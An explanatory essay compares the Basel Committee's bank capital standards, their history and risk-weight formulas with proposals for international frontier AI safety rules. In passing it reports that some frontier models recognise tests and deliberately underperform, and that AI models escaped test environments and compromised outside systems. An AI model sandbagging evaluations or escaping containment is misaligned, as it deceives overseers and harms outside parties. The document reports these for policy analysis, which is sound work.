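# Lessons from banking standard-setting for international frontier AI safety rules

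## What are the Basel standards, and why compare them with AI safety rules?

The Basel standards are international rules on how banks fund themselves and manage risk. They are written by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1974 and named after the Swiss city where it meets. The best-known standard sets a minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from sources that can absorb losses, chiefly its shareholders. No treaty requires countries to adopt these rules, but nearly every country with internationally active banks has adopted some version of them. For this reason, the Committee is often cited as a precedent by people who want common safety rules for the most capable AI systems, which governments have not yet agreed on.

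### Bank capital

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans, bonds and cash. Its liabilities are what it owes, mainly to depositors. Capital is the part of its funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose a bank has lent out 100 million francs, of which 95 million came from depositors and 5 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 3 million, the remaining 97 million still covers the deposits, and the shareholders' stake shrinks to 2 million. If they fail to repay 7 million, the shareholders have nothing left and the depositors are 2 million short. The bank lends out capital like its other funding rather than keeping it in a vault. It is called capital because the people who provided it bear losses first.

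Depositors who suspect a bank can't repay everyone have good reason to withdraw at once, because the bank pays the first to withdraw in full and may have nothing left for the last. To pay them, it may have to sell assets quickly for less than their normal value, which further reduces its capital and frightens more depositors. A run can therefore bring down a bank whose original losses were modest.

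Shareholders nonetheless have a reason to keep capital thin. If the loans in the example earn 1 million francs a year after costs, the owners make 20% on their 5 million. If they had put up 10 million, they would make only a little over 10%. Thin capital also raises the chance of failure, but shareholders can lose no more than their stake, and other people bear the rest of the damage. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025) count more than 150 systemic banking crises around the world since 1970 in *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by members of the Committee's secretariat. They cite an estimate that the median loss for high-income economies is about 35% of a year's output, accumulated over three years. Government support in the median crisis has added more than 20% of GDP to public debt.

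The ordinary pricing of loans and deposits does not make a bank pay for that risk. Governments have added to the problem by insuring small deposits, and central banks have added to it by lending to banks in trouble. These measures calm depositors but also give them less reason to ask how much capital their bank has. Capital requirements exist partly to stop banks from exploiting this protection. The long-run record is consistent with this argument. Esho and colleagues show that banks' capital fell markedly relative to their assets over the past 180 years, with a recent uptick after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The decline suggests that banks had little desire to hold more capital, though it does not prove that they have too little.

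One country's lax rules can harm others in two ways. The more visible is contagion. Bankhaus Herstatt was a medium-sized German bank that lost heavily on currency trading, much of it through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. When it failed in 1974, New York's interbank market, where banks lend to one another, came to a standstill, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. The failure hurt American banks, though American supervisors could not have prevented it.

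The slower route is competition. A bank that needs less capital can offer cheaper loans and still give its owners the same return, so it takes business from banks in stricter countries. Governments in those countries then come under pressure to relax their own rules. Banks can also move activities into subsidiaries wherever the requirements are lowest. In its official history, the Basel Committee names removing "competitive inequality" between countries as one of two motives for its first capital standard, alongside the stability of the international banking system. Equal rules can serve the first motive without serving the second if they are too weak.

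### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the Herstatt failure. It has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, hosts the Committee and provides a small secretariat, staffed mostly by officials on loan from the members. Senior supervisors and central bankers with the authority to commit their institutions attend its meetings. A separate group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee and endorses its major decisions.

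The Basel Committee has very little formal power under its charter (2018). It decides by consensus, so a determined member can hold up a standard. It must publish each draft standard for comment, normally for 90 days, and anyone, including banks, can respond. The final standard has no legal force, but members promise to write it into their own law, through their own rule-making process and by a deadline the Committee sets. They may also set stricter rules. A bank in Toronto therefore follows Canadian rules based on the Basel standard, and answers to a Canadian supervisor if it breaks them. Since 2012, members have reviewed one another's rules for consistency with the standards.

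The Committee first addressed which country's supervisor should watch which part of an international bank, and moved on to capital in the 1980s. Basel I, published in 1988, required capital equal to at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Basel II, published in 2004, made the calculation more detailed and let banks use their own models for much more of it, with their supervisors' approval. Basel III, published in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required more and better capital. It also added requirements for cash and easily sold assets, and a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure and ignores risk weights. The Committee completed Basel III in 2017 with an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the figure from the regulator's method.

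### Rules for frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training uses a very large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers repeatedly and improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Regulators are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, since better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

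A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a model or its developer is subject to a rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule based on one in June 2026. Coin Insider reported that it would require every model above the threshold to undergo an outside audit covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Such a threshold determines only which models must be examined, not whether they are dangerous.

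A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, judged by tests, that triggers stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to give a novice substantial help making a biological weapon. Capability thresholds come closer to what regulators care about, but they depend on the quality of the tests. Researchers have shown that some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it.

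AI developers set most of the capability thresholds in use today. Each leading company publishes a safety framework that sets out which capability thresholds the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches one. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* describes these frameworks as internal policies that also cover model evaluation and incident reporting. Unless a law requires otherwise, the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

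The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that systems a developer uses only internally and never intends to sell, which are often its most capable, remain largely outside any formal regime.

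### The case for the comparison

Four features of international banking recur in frontier AI, and the case for learning from Basel rests on finding all of them together.

Both fields contain a small number of large firms that operate across many countries. The Basel Committee writes its standards for internationally active banks and leaves the treatment of small local lenders to each country. Proposals for AI similarly target only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Having few firms makes supervision practicable, but it also means that each firm may be as powerful as the regulator overseeing it. *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) makes this point about online safety and Elon Musk's company xAI. It argues that individual regulators can stand up to such a firm only if they set the same expectations and apply them together, as the Basel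 Committee encourages bank supervisors to do.

Harm in both fields crosses borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes the basic AI case, in which a system built in one country enables someone in a second to attack a third, or several at once. Mehta adds a case closer to a banking panic, in which a technique for getting round the safeguards of one company's system may also work on similar systems at other companies, and may spread before any of them has finished its review. The mechanism differs from the one in the Herstatt failure. Bank failures spread largely through money that banks owe one another, and supervisors can in principle trace those debts, but there is no comparable record of the weaknesses that AI models share.

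Regulators in both fields must also work with proxies, because nobody can observe the probability that a bank will fail next year or that an AI model will contribute to a disaster. Bank supervisors sort a bank's assets into categories, assign each a risk weight and treat the total as a measure of danger. AI regulators use training compute and test results. Mehta makes the parallel explicit with a measure that scales a model's training compute by how independently the model acts and how widely people use it. He defends its roughness by pointing out that risk-weighted assets are estimates too, and that supervisors have found them useful. That is fair, but the Basel Committee itself acknowledges that many people stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported during the 2007–09 crisis.

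Finally, governments in both fields fear putting their own firms at a disadvantage. The capital rules of the 1980s raised the worry that strict countries would lose business to lax ones. In AI, the worry centres on competition between the United States and China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an American administration that publicly resists a strict regulator for fear of slowing its companies in that competition, while officials concede in private that a hands-off approach is untenable. A common standard can reduce this fear because a government gives up less by being strict when its rivals are equally strict. This works only if the rivals that matter join the agreement and each can tell whether the others are complying.

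Capital has no exact counterpart in AI. It makes the owners' money absorb losses first, which gives them a reason to be careful. The AI proposals mostly require more testing, tighter security, outside audits and slower release instead. They share the structure of the Basel rule, in which an obligation grows with a measured quantity.

### Who draws the comparison

Pablo Hernández de Cos compared AI regulation with financial regulation in January 2024, when he was both chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain. In an interview with the Financial Times (2024), he urged world leaders to draw on financial regulation in dealing with AI. The newspaper called it a "blueprint", but his own words, quoted by Prakash (2024) in *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, were more cautious. He said that perhaps the world could "to a certain extent leverage from this experience".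 He argued that supervisors had kept cooperating, and the financial system had stayed stable, through a pandemic and two wars. He also warned that AI, if badly managed, "could change the course of history, not necessarily for the good". He offered no design for an AI body, and he conceded in the same interview that common agreements were becoming harder to reach.

Hernández de Cos's underlying argument is that financial stability is a global public good. Everybody benefits from a public good whether or not they have paid for it, so each country is tempted to leave the paying to others. By March 2026 he was General Manager of the BIS, and in a Geneva lecture, *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), he said that financial stability requires international cooperation for this reason. Protection from AI accidents and misuse is also a global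 public good wherever the harm would cross borders.

The 2024 proposal met some scepticism from industry. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition, whose reaction was published by the technology news site Verdict, saw no parallel. He argued that hundreds of thousands of language models already ran on personal computers, out of any regulator's reach, and that governments disagreed about whether to encourage the technology or restrict it. The first objection has less force against rules confined to the frontier, where training still takes resources that few companies have, although openly released models do narrow the gap. The second is central, because a committee that decides by consensus can do nothing without some shared view of the problem.

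Others have made the comparison in more detail. Microsoft invited specialists on aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial institutions to a workshop and published their case studies, one of which covers the Basel Committee and related bodies. The company concluded that it was more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution it should copy. Mehta's comparison is the most detailed, matching six elements of Basel III with AI equivalents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named global financial standards as one of three models for a US-led forum, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman seeks new world order for AI* (2026).

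In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body based on a second financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an American organisation that is funded by the brokerage industry and regulates brokers under the supervision of a federal agency (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring such a body together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). FINRA regulates firms directly within one country, whereas the Basel Committee consists of public officials from many countries and has no direct authority over any bank.

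The Basel Committee has never had enforcement powers of its own. National supervisors examine the banks and impose the penalties, under laws that each country passed because it had reached an agreement with its competitors. Recent proposals for international AI standards, however, call for enforcement. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leading democracies to accept the AI companies' offer of common standards on condition that the results could be enforced. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that a large group of scientists asked for such a body in October 2026. Checking compliance would be hard for any such body. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can walk round an aircraft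 or an enrichment plant but see little of what happens inside a data centre.

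## How did rival countries come to agree on a banking standard?

The Basel Committee had no capital standard for its first decade. Between 1980 and 1982 its members agreed in principle that their definitions of capital should converge and that riskier assets should require more of it, but none of them was in a hurry. A debt crisis in Latin America and an angry US Congress then pushed them to move faster.

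### From the debt crisis to the 1988 agreement

Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American governments soon followed. Large American banks had lent heavily to these governments and already had little capital to absorb losses. Their capital had fallen from 8.1% of assets in 1960 to 5.8% in 1980, according to *Varieties of Regulation*, an Oxford thesis (Prabhakar, 2013). In 1983, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required each federal bank regulator to set capital requirements. The Act also directed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs.

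American banks objected that higher capital requirements would put them at a disadvantage, especially against Japanese banks. According to the Cato Institute, Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement. The banks' fear had some basis, since Japanese banks' share of the assets of the world's twenty largest banks grew from just over a quarter in 1981 to 70% in 1988. Many American bankers blamed laxer capital rules in Japan.

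The American regulators also disagreed among themselves. In 1985 they settled on minimum capital of 6% of total assets, whatever the assets were, though the Federal Reserve treated the figure as a guideline. In January 1986 the Federal Reserve proposed sorting assets into four categories of risk instead. The American Bankers Association opposed this, as did William Seidman, who chaired the agency that insures American deposits. Seidman did not want regulators deciding which assets were riskiest. The Federal Reserve had recently fought off a plan by Vice President George H. W. Bush to take away most of its supervisory powers.

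In March 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked the central bank governors of the Group of Ten to give new impetus to the Basel Committee's work on capital, and they told the Committee to carry on. Two years later its members had still not begun to bargain seriously. They could not agree on what counted as capital, because each country favoured a definition that suited its existing banks. Everyone accepted shareholders' money and retained profits. American and British banks also relied on subordinated debt, meaning bonds whose holders are repaid only after other creditors. Japanese banks wanted to count paper gains on shares they owned. German law allowed neither subordinated debt nor paper gains to count.

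On 2 September 1986 Volcker raised the matter over dinner at the home of Robin Leigh-Pemberton, Governor of the Bank of England. Leigh-Pemberton was under pressure too. The Chancellor of the Exchequer was considering taking supervision away from the Bank of England after a London bank, Johnson Matthey Bankers, got into difficulty in 1984 by lending too much to a few weak borrowers. The two central banks largely agreed, and in early 1987 they announced a bilateral accord with a common definition of capital and a set of risk weights. Other countries now faced a rule written by the regulators of the two main financial centres, who could apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate there. Jacques Delors, President of the European Commission, complained that such accords violated Community law.

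When the Committee met at Gerzensee in Switzerland that April, the Americans and British began to make concessions, moving to a stricter definition of capital that European governments had been negotiating in Brussels. It divided capital into two tiers. The upper tier contained only shareholders' money and disclosed reserves, and had to make up at least half the total. Peter Cooke, the Committee's chairman, later proposed a minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, half of it from the upper tier. Japanese banks could count 45% of their paper gains towards the lower tier. Japan had wanted up to 70%, but backed down when the German negotiators showed they were willing to suspend the talks over it.

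Germany had the strictest rules and held out longest. It won limits on how much subordinated debt and loan-loss reserves could count as capital, and a low risk weight for the Pfandbrief, a German mortgage bond. Even then, its delegation agreed only to set aside its reservations, on the condition that the text record its preference for a strict definition of capital. The Committee published its proposals in December 1987, and the governors endorsed the final version in July 1988, about eighteen months after the American and British announcement.

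### Why they agreed

One explanation is that the central bankers shared an understanding of the problem. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, argued that new financial instruments had left national regulation largely ineffective for global banks, and officials who had met in Basel for years came to see this in similar terms. Their shared understanding explains why they could draft a standard so quickly once they wanted one. Every member already regulated capital and thought of it as protection against losses, and a working group had proposed risk weights by 1983. But this understanding was not enough to produce an agreement, since the same officials had made no progress between 1984 and 1986. Cooke said there could be "no certainty, no dogma" about how much capital was enough.

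Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, saw a more self-interested motive. In their model, politicians propose international institutions to solve problems at home, and sometimes design them to make foreigners pay. Congress wanted safer banks and American banks wanted relief from Japanese competition, so a rule that raised Japanese banks' costs could satisfy both. Oatley and Nabors concluded that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

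Prabhakar's evidence counts against part of this. Japanese banks could raise money from shareholders more cheaply than American banks could, so their yearly cost of complying was lower. The Federal Reserve also conceded readily on paper gains, which an agency determined to hurt Japanese banks would be unlikely to do. Japan's finance ministry wanted tighter rules but faced resistance from the country's large banks, so foreign pressure helped it. A former Bank of England official told Prabhakar that the Japanese were "willing participants". This evidence makes it doubtful that the accord moved much of the cost onto Japan, but it is weaker evidence about what Congress hoped for when it asked for an agreement.

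The political scientist Beth Simmons put more weight on the size of the dominant financial centre. A country with markets as large as America's can choose the rule that suits it and leave others to judge whether they can risk a different one. Her argument fits the timing well, since three years of discussion had produced little before the bilateral accord, but it fits the content of the final standard badly. The United States and Britain had the most market power and used it to force a negotiation, yet they gave up their own definition of capital, and Germany got much of what it asked for because the Committee works by consensus.

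David Andrew Singer, in *Regulating Capital* (2007), explains why the push came from Washington and London. Regulators anger the industry if they tighten the rules and make it less competitive, but if they don't, the legislature may intervene after the next crisis. An international standard eases this dilemma by raising requirements for foreign competitors too. The US and British central banks both faced the dilemma in 1986. Germany had settled its own dispute with a new banking law in 1985 and had no comparable need for a standard.

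Prabhakar offers a variant in which the Federal Reserve's main opponents were the other American regulators. The Fed could use an agreement reached in Basel to pressure them, since they would have to accept it or embarrass their country by refusing. This tactic only partly worked, because the deposit insurer got a leverage ratio in return for going along. Prabhakar's archival evidence on motive is good, though he chose the American case because his theory was likely to succeed there. He also calls the 1988 standard "shallow", meaning that it changed little. That is fair for the definition of capital but not for the 8% minimum, which had no international predecessor.

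Singer's explanation is the most useful for forecasting because an outsider can look for its condition in advance. The leading country's regulators must be under pressure at home to tighten the rules and find it too damaging to do so alone.

### A case study written for AI

In 2023 a researcher sponsored by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy spent about six weeks on a case study of the Basel standards, to inform possible standards for AI and biosecurity. The researcher drew on documents and interviews and called the full report "fairly scrappy". Its summary mistakenly gives the Committee's founding year as 1930, the year the BIS was founded.

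The study's main lesson was that consensus takes years of consultation and personal contact, and that a standard can start simple and improve. It also found that Basel I owed a good deal to favourable circumstances. Earlier bank failures had shown everyone what the Committee was trying to prevent, the ten or so countries involved held most of the world's banking capital, and the United States wanted an agreement. These findings are consistent with the archives. However, the emphasis on consensus needs some qualification, because the patient consultation of 1984–86 achieved little until two members went ahead without the rest.

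The author thought a near-term attempt at a Basel-like standard for AI would be premature without much more agreement about the problem. It also seemed likely to do worse than Basel unless there were many early warnings short of a catastrophe. AI also involves malicious users, and a consensus-based process may be of limited help against them. The author warned against relying on standards to slow AI down, since they take so long to agree. Voluntary standards still seemed worthwhile because they could build up the people and institutions that a later agreement would need.

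Some of those early warnings have since appeared. In October 2026, Reuters reported on a series of incidents in which AI models escaped badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. There is still no agreement on what the incidents mean. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has attributed them mainly to engineering failures, and the European Union's technology chief said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

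### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Countries without a leading AI developer have made many of the recent proposals. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, as did the President of the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and to 26 by 25 September, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026). The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France and Japan did not sign at the launch.

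The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They are more tentative about institutions, asking UN members to "explore" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a framework convention on AI safety in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). This kind of treaty, like the UN's on climate change, sets out principles and creates institutions, and governments can add detailed obligations later. Balakrishnan also suggested a technical body that would do for AI some of what existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to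 AI development.

Volcker had good reasons to avoid a treaty, which would have required him to agree a position with rival American regulators and the State Department before negotiating, and then win ratification at home. A UN convention on AI would give a say to countries that had none in Basel in 1988, but it would probably take much longer. The UN already has a forum of that breadth, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. 170 countries took part in its first session in July 2026, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay and her co-author and co-lead, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed that the UN build a common baseline from existing codes and give its scientific panel a formal channel into the negotiations before the next session in May.

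On 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks. Their proposal is narrower than the headlines suggested. They want such models to start out isolated from external networks, and the body to keep a register of significant security incidents.

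Britain, France and Japan did sign the next government statement, on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. The United States and China again did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. Those three companies had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

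Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four elements: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government has to accept any of this yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The choice of forum matters because the United States and China both belong to the G20. In September, Garekar described "nascent efforts" to set up direct talks between the two.

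### Could the United States impose a standard again?

Two conditions behind the 1987–88 bargain hold reasonably well for AI. There has been a run of alarming incidents, although they are easier to explain away than the debt crisis, which left losses that anyone could find in a bank's accounts. The industry is also concentrated, with nearly all the leading developers based in the United States or China.

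However, the United States has no binding federal AI standard to export. When Volcker went to dinner in London, Congress had already passed a banking law, American regulators had settled on a minimum ratio, and his staff had published a proposal based on risk. For AI, the White House has only a voluntary accord. On Singer's account, officials without a binding rule at home have little reason to seek one abroad. An American law that imposed real costs on developers could change this quickly, because the companies would want their foreign competitors to bear the same costs.

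American bankers who worried about Japan wanted a common rule because they expected Japan to end up following it, whereas American officials who worry about China treat the rivalry as a reason to avoid strict rules, presumably because they do not expect China to adopt them. Countries negotiating over AI also have no agreed quantity to bargain over. The Paris signatories have only committed to developing common ways to evaluate models, which puts them roughly where the Basel Committee was in 1982.

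If Congress passed a binding rule, the United States could probably repeat Volcker's manoeuvre among its allies. Britain would again be the natural partner, since its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. In October the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models. Developers in other allied countries depend heavily on American chips, cloud services and customers, so their governments would find it hard to stay out of a joint American and British standard. In banking, a general accord followed the bilateral one after about eighteen months.

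China would be much harder to pressure into an agreement than Japan was. Japan relied on the United States for its defence, its banks needed New York and London, and its finance ministry welcomed the pressure. Chinese developers have a very large market at home and release many of their models for anyone to download, so losing American customers would hurt them less. The United States controls access to the most advanced chips, but it already restricts their sale to China, so it would probably have to offer to relax those restrictions in return for agreement.

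Germany is therefore a better guide to China's likely behaviour than Japan. It was content with its own rules, preferred to negotiate in Brussels and could have blocked the agreement, so the others changed the text until it stopped objecting. If China joins an AI standard, it will probably be on similar terms, and the standard will be narrower than one the United States could write with its allies. Whether China joins depends on its leaders fearing accidents with their own systems enough to want a rule, whereas German officials already wanted well-capitalised banks. Balakrishnan said in September that China blames a century of humiliation on having missed the industrial revolution, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again".

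## How does risk weighting turn a bank's assets into a capital requirement?

The 1988 rule required a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, to be at least 8%. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage, called the risk weight, and adds up the results. Later versions of the rule kept the 8% minimum but changed how banks determine the weights.

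### Fixed weights

Take again the bank with 100 million francs of assets and 5 million of capital, all of it shareholders' money. Under Basel I its risk-weighted assets might look like this, in millions of francs:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
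| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of 57 million, or 4.56 million francs. It has 5 million, a ratio of 8.8%, so it passes.

Now suppose the bank lends 20 million francs to companies as mortgages of the same value are repaid. Its total assets are still 100 million, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 67 million and it needs 5.36 million of capital, which it doesn't have. If it had instead moved 20 million from company loans into government bonds, its risk-weighted assets would have fallen to 37 million and its capital requirement to 2.96 million.

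A ratio of capital to total assets would treat all three banks alike. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of Basel I, argues that weights allow fairer comparisons between countries whose banks hold different kinds of assets, and do not discourage banks from holding safe assets that they can sell quickly. Weights also make it easier to count promises that do not yet appear among a bank's assets. If the example bank promises to lend a company 10 million francs at any time over the next two years, Basel I counts half of the promised loan, which adds 5 million francs to risk-weighted assets and 400,000 francs to the capital requirement. A promise lasting a year or less adds nothing.

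The weights were crude. The text lists only five (the fifth, 10%, was an option for some public-sector debt) and describes the judgements behind them as "broad-brush". Every loan to a private company carried a 100% weight, whether the company dominated its industry or was close to bankruptcy. Since weaker companies pay more interest, a bank that wanted the best return on its capital had a reason to prefer lending to them.

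### Letting banks estimate the risk

Basel II let banks choose between a standardised approach and an internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which large banks had pressed for. Under the standardised approach, the regulator still sets the weights, though with more categories than in 1988. Under the IRB approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates how risky each borrower is and puts those estimates into the Committee's formula.

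The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose after selling any collateral, and exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe when it defaults. Every bank using the approach estimates PD, but only those on its advanced version also estimate LGD and EAD.

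Multiplying a loan's probability of default (PD), its loss given default (LGD) and the amount owed at default gives the expected loss. A loan of 10 million francs with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45% has an expected loss of 45,000 francs a year. A bank should cover this from the interest it charges and from money it has already set aside. Capital is meant to cover the losses in years when far more borrowers default than usual.

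To estimate how bad such a year could be, the Committee adapted a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and partly on the company's own luck. The formula sets the economy to a state so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and gives the share of similar borrowers that would default in it. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out in a form equivalent to this:

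K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

K is the capital required per franc lent. N(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and G is its inverse, so G(0.01) is −2.33, the point with 1% of the curve below it. G(0.999) is 3.09 and represents a one-in-a-thousand bad year, which is the 99.9% confidence level. R, the correlation, measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the economy. N(...) is the default rate in that bad year, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the expected loss, which the bank has already covered. Multiplying K by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, converts it into a risk weight to which the 8% minimum can be applied.

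The Committee sets the correlation itself. For large companies it is

R = 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) + 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD)

which falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, on the reasoning that weak companies tend to fail for reasons of their own. The maturity adjustment makes longer loans cost more capital. For a loan with two and a half years to run it equals 1 / (1 − 1.5b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

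Here is the calculation for one such company loan with an LGD of 45%, first with a PD of 1% and then with a PD of 0.5%. The figures are rounded.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, as a share of the loan | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
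| Capital per franc lent (K) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

These weights match the official ones in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). On a loan of 10 million francs, the bank needs about 739,000 francs of capital if it estimates the probability of default at 1%, and 557,000 if it estimates 0.5%. Basel I would have required 800,000 in both cases.

It is hard to check which estimate is right. A bank with 200 such borrowers would average two defaults a year if the true PD is 1%, and one if it is 0.5%. But at a true PD of 1%, the bank has about a 40% chance of one default or none in a given year, even if defaults are independent. A supervisor who suspects that the lower estimate is too generous may need many years of data to show it.

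The same choice substantially changes the capital required for the whole balance sheet. Suppose the bank's mortgages have a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 25%, which gives them a risk weight of 19.5%. Its loans to other banks have a PD of 0.05%, which gives them a weight of 19.7%, and its government bonds still have a weight of zero. With company loans at a PD of 1%, risk-weighted assets are 44.7 million francs and required capital is 3.58 million. With company loans at 0.5%, they are 35.7 million and 2.85 million. Under Basel I, the bank needed 4.56 million in capital for the same assets.

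Taken literally, the 99.9% level means that a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee explained that it chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates and in the model itself, so the figure should not be read as a forecast. Nobody has a thousand years of loan data, so the size of the losses in such a year comes from the assumed bell curve.

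The Committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, because most banks and supervisors would have struggled with anything more complex. This works only if the bank has many small loans and a single common factor links their defaults. A bank that has lent mainly to hotels in one resort therefore gets the same weights as a bank with equally risky borrowers spread across many industries, even though one bad season could ruin the first bank.

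### The output floor and the leverage ratio

Banks' models produced very different weights for similar assets, partly because some banks tuned their models to save capital. The output floor limits how much a bank can save this way. Under the Basel Committee's current *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standardised approach. It must use the first figure or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher. On the Committee's timetable, the share is 65% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in January 2028. Basel II had a similar temporary floor, based on the 1988 requirement.

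The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* requires Tier 1 capital, the upper tier, of at least 3% of total exposure. Exposure is broadly the accounting value of assets plus items such as promises to lend, and collateral and guarantees generally do not reduce it. All of the example bank's capital is Tier 1, so the same 5 million francs counts in full towards both ratios.

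The table below applies both limits to the example bank, in millions of francs. For simplicity, it uses the full 72.5% floor and the Basel I weights for the standardised approach. The "safer mix" is the same balance sheet with 20 million moved from company loans into government bonds.

| | Company loans at PD 1% | Company loans at PD 0.5% | Safer mix, PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets from the bank's models | 44.7 | 35.7 | 21.7 |
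| Output floor | 41.3 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Capital at 8% of the higher figure | 3.58 | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Capital under the leverage ratio | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Which rule decides | Bank's models | Output floor | Leverage ratio |

In the first column, the bank's models reduce its capital requirement, but not enough to reach the floor. In the second column, the floor cancels more than half of the capital the bank would have saved by halving its estimate, and any further cut in the estimate would save nothing. Because the floor applies only to the total, the bank in the first column can still weight its mortgages at 19.5%, where the standardised figure is 50%, as its company loans keep the total above the floor.

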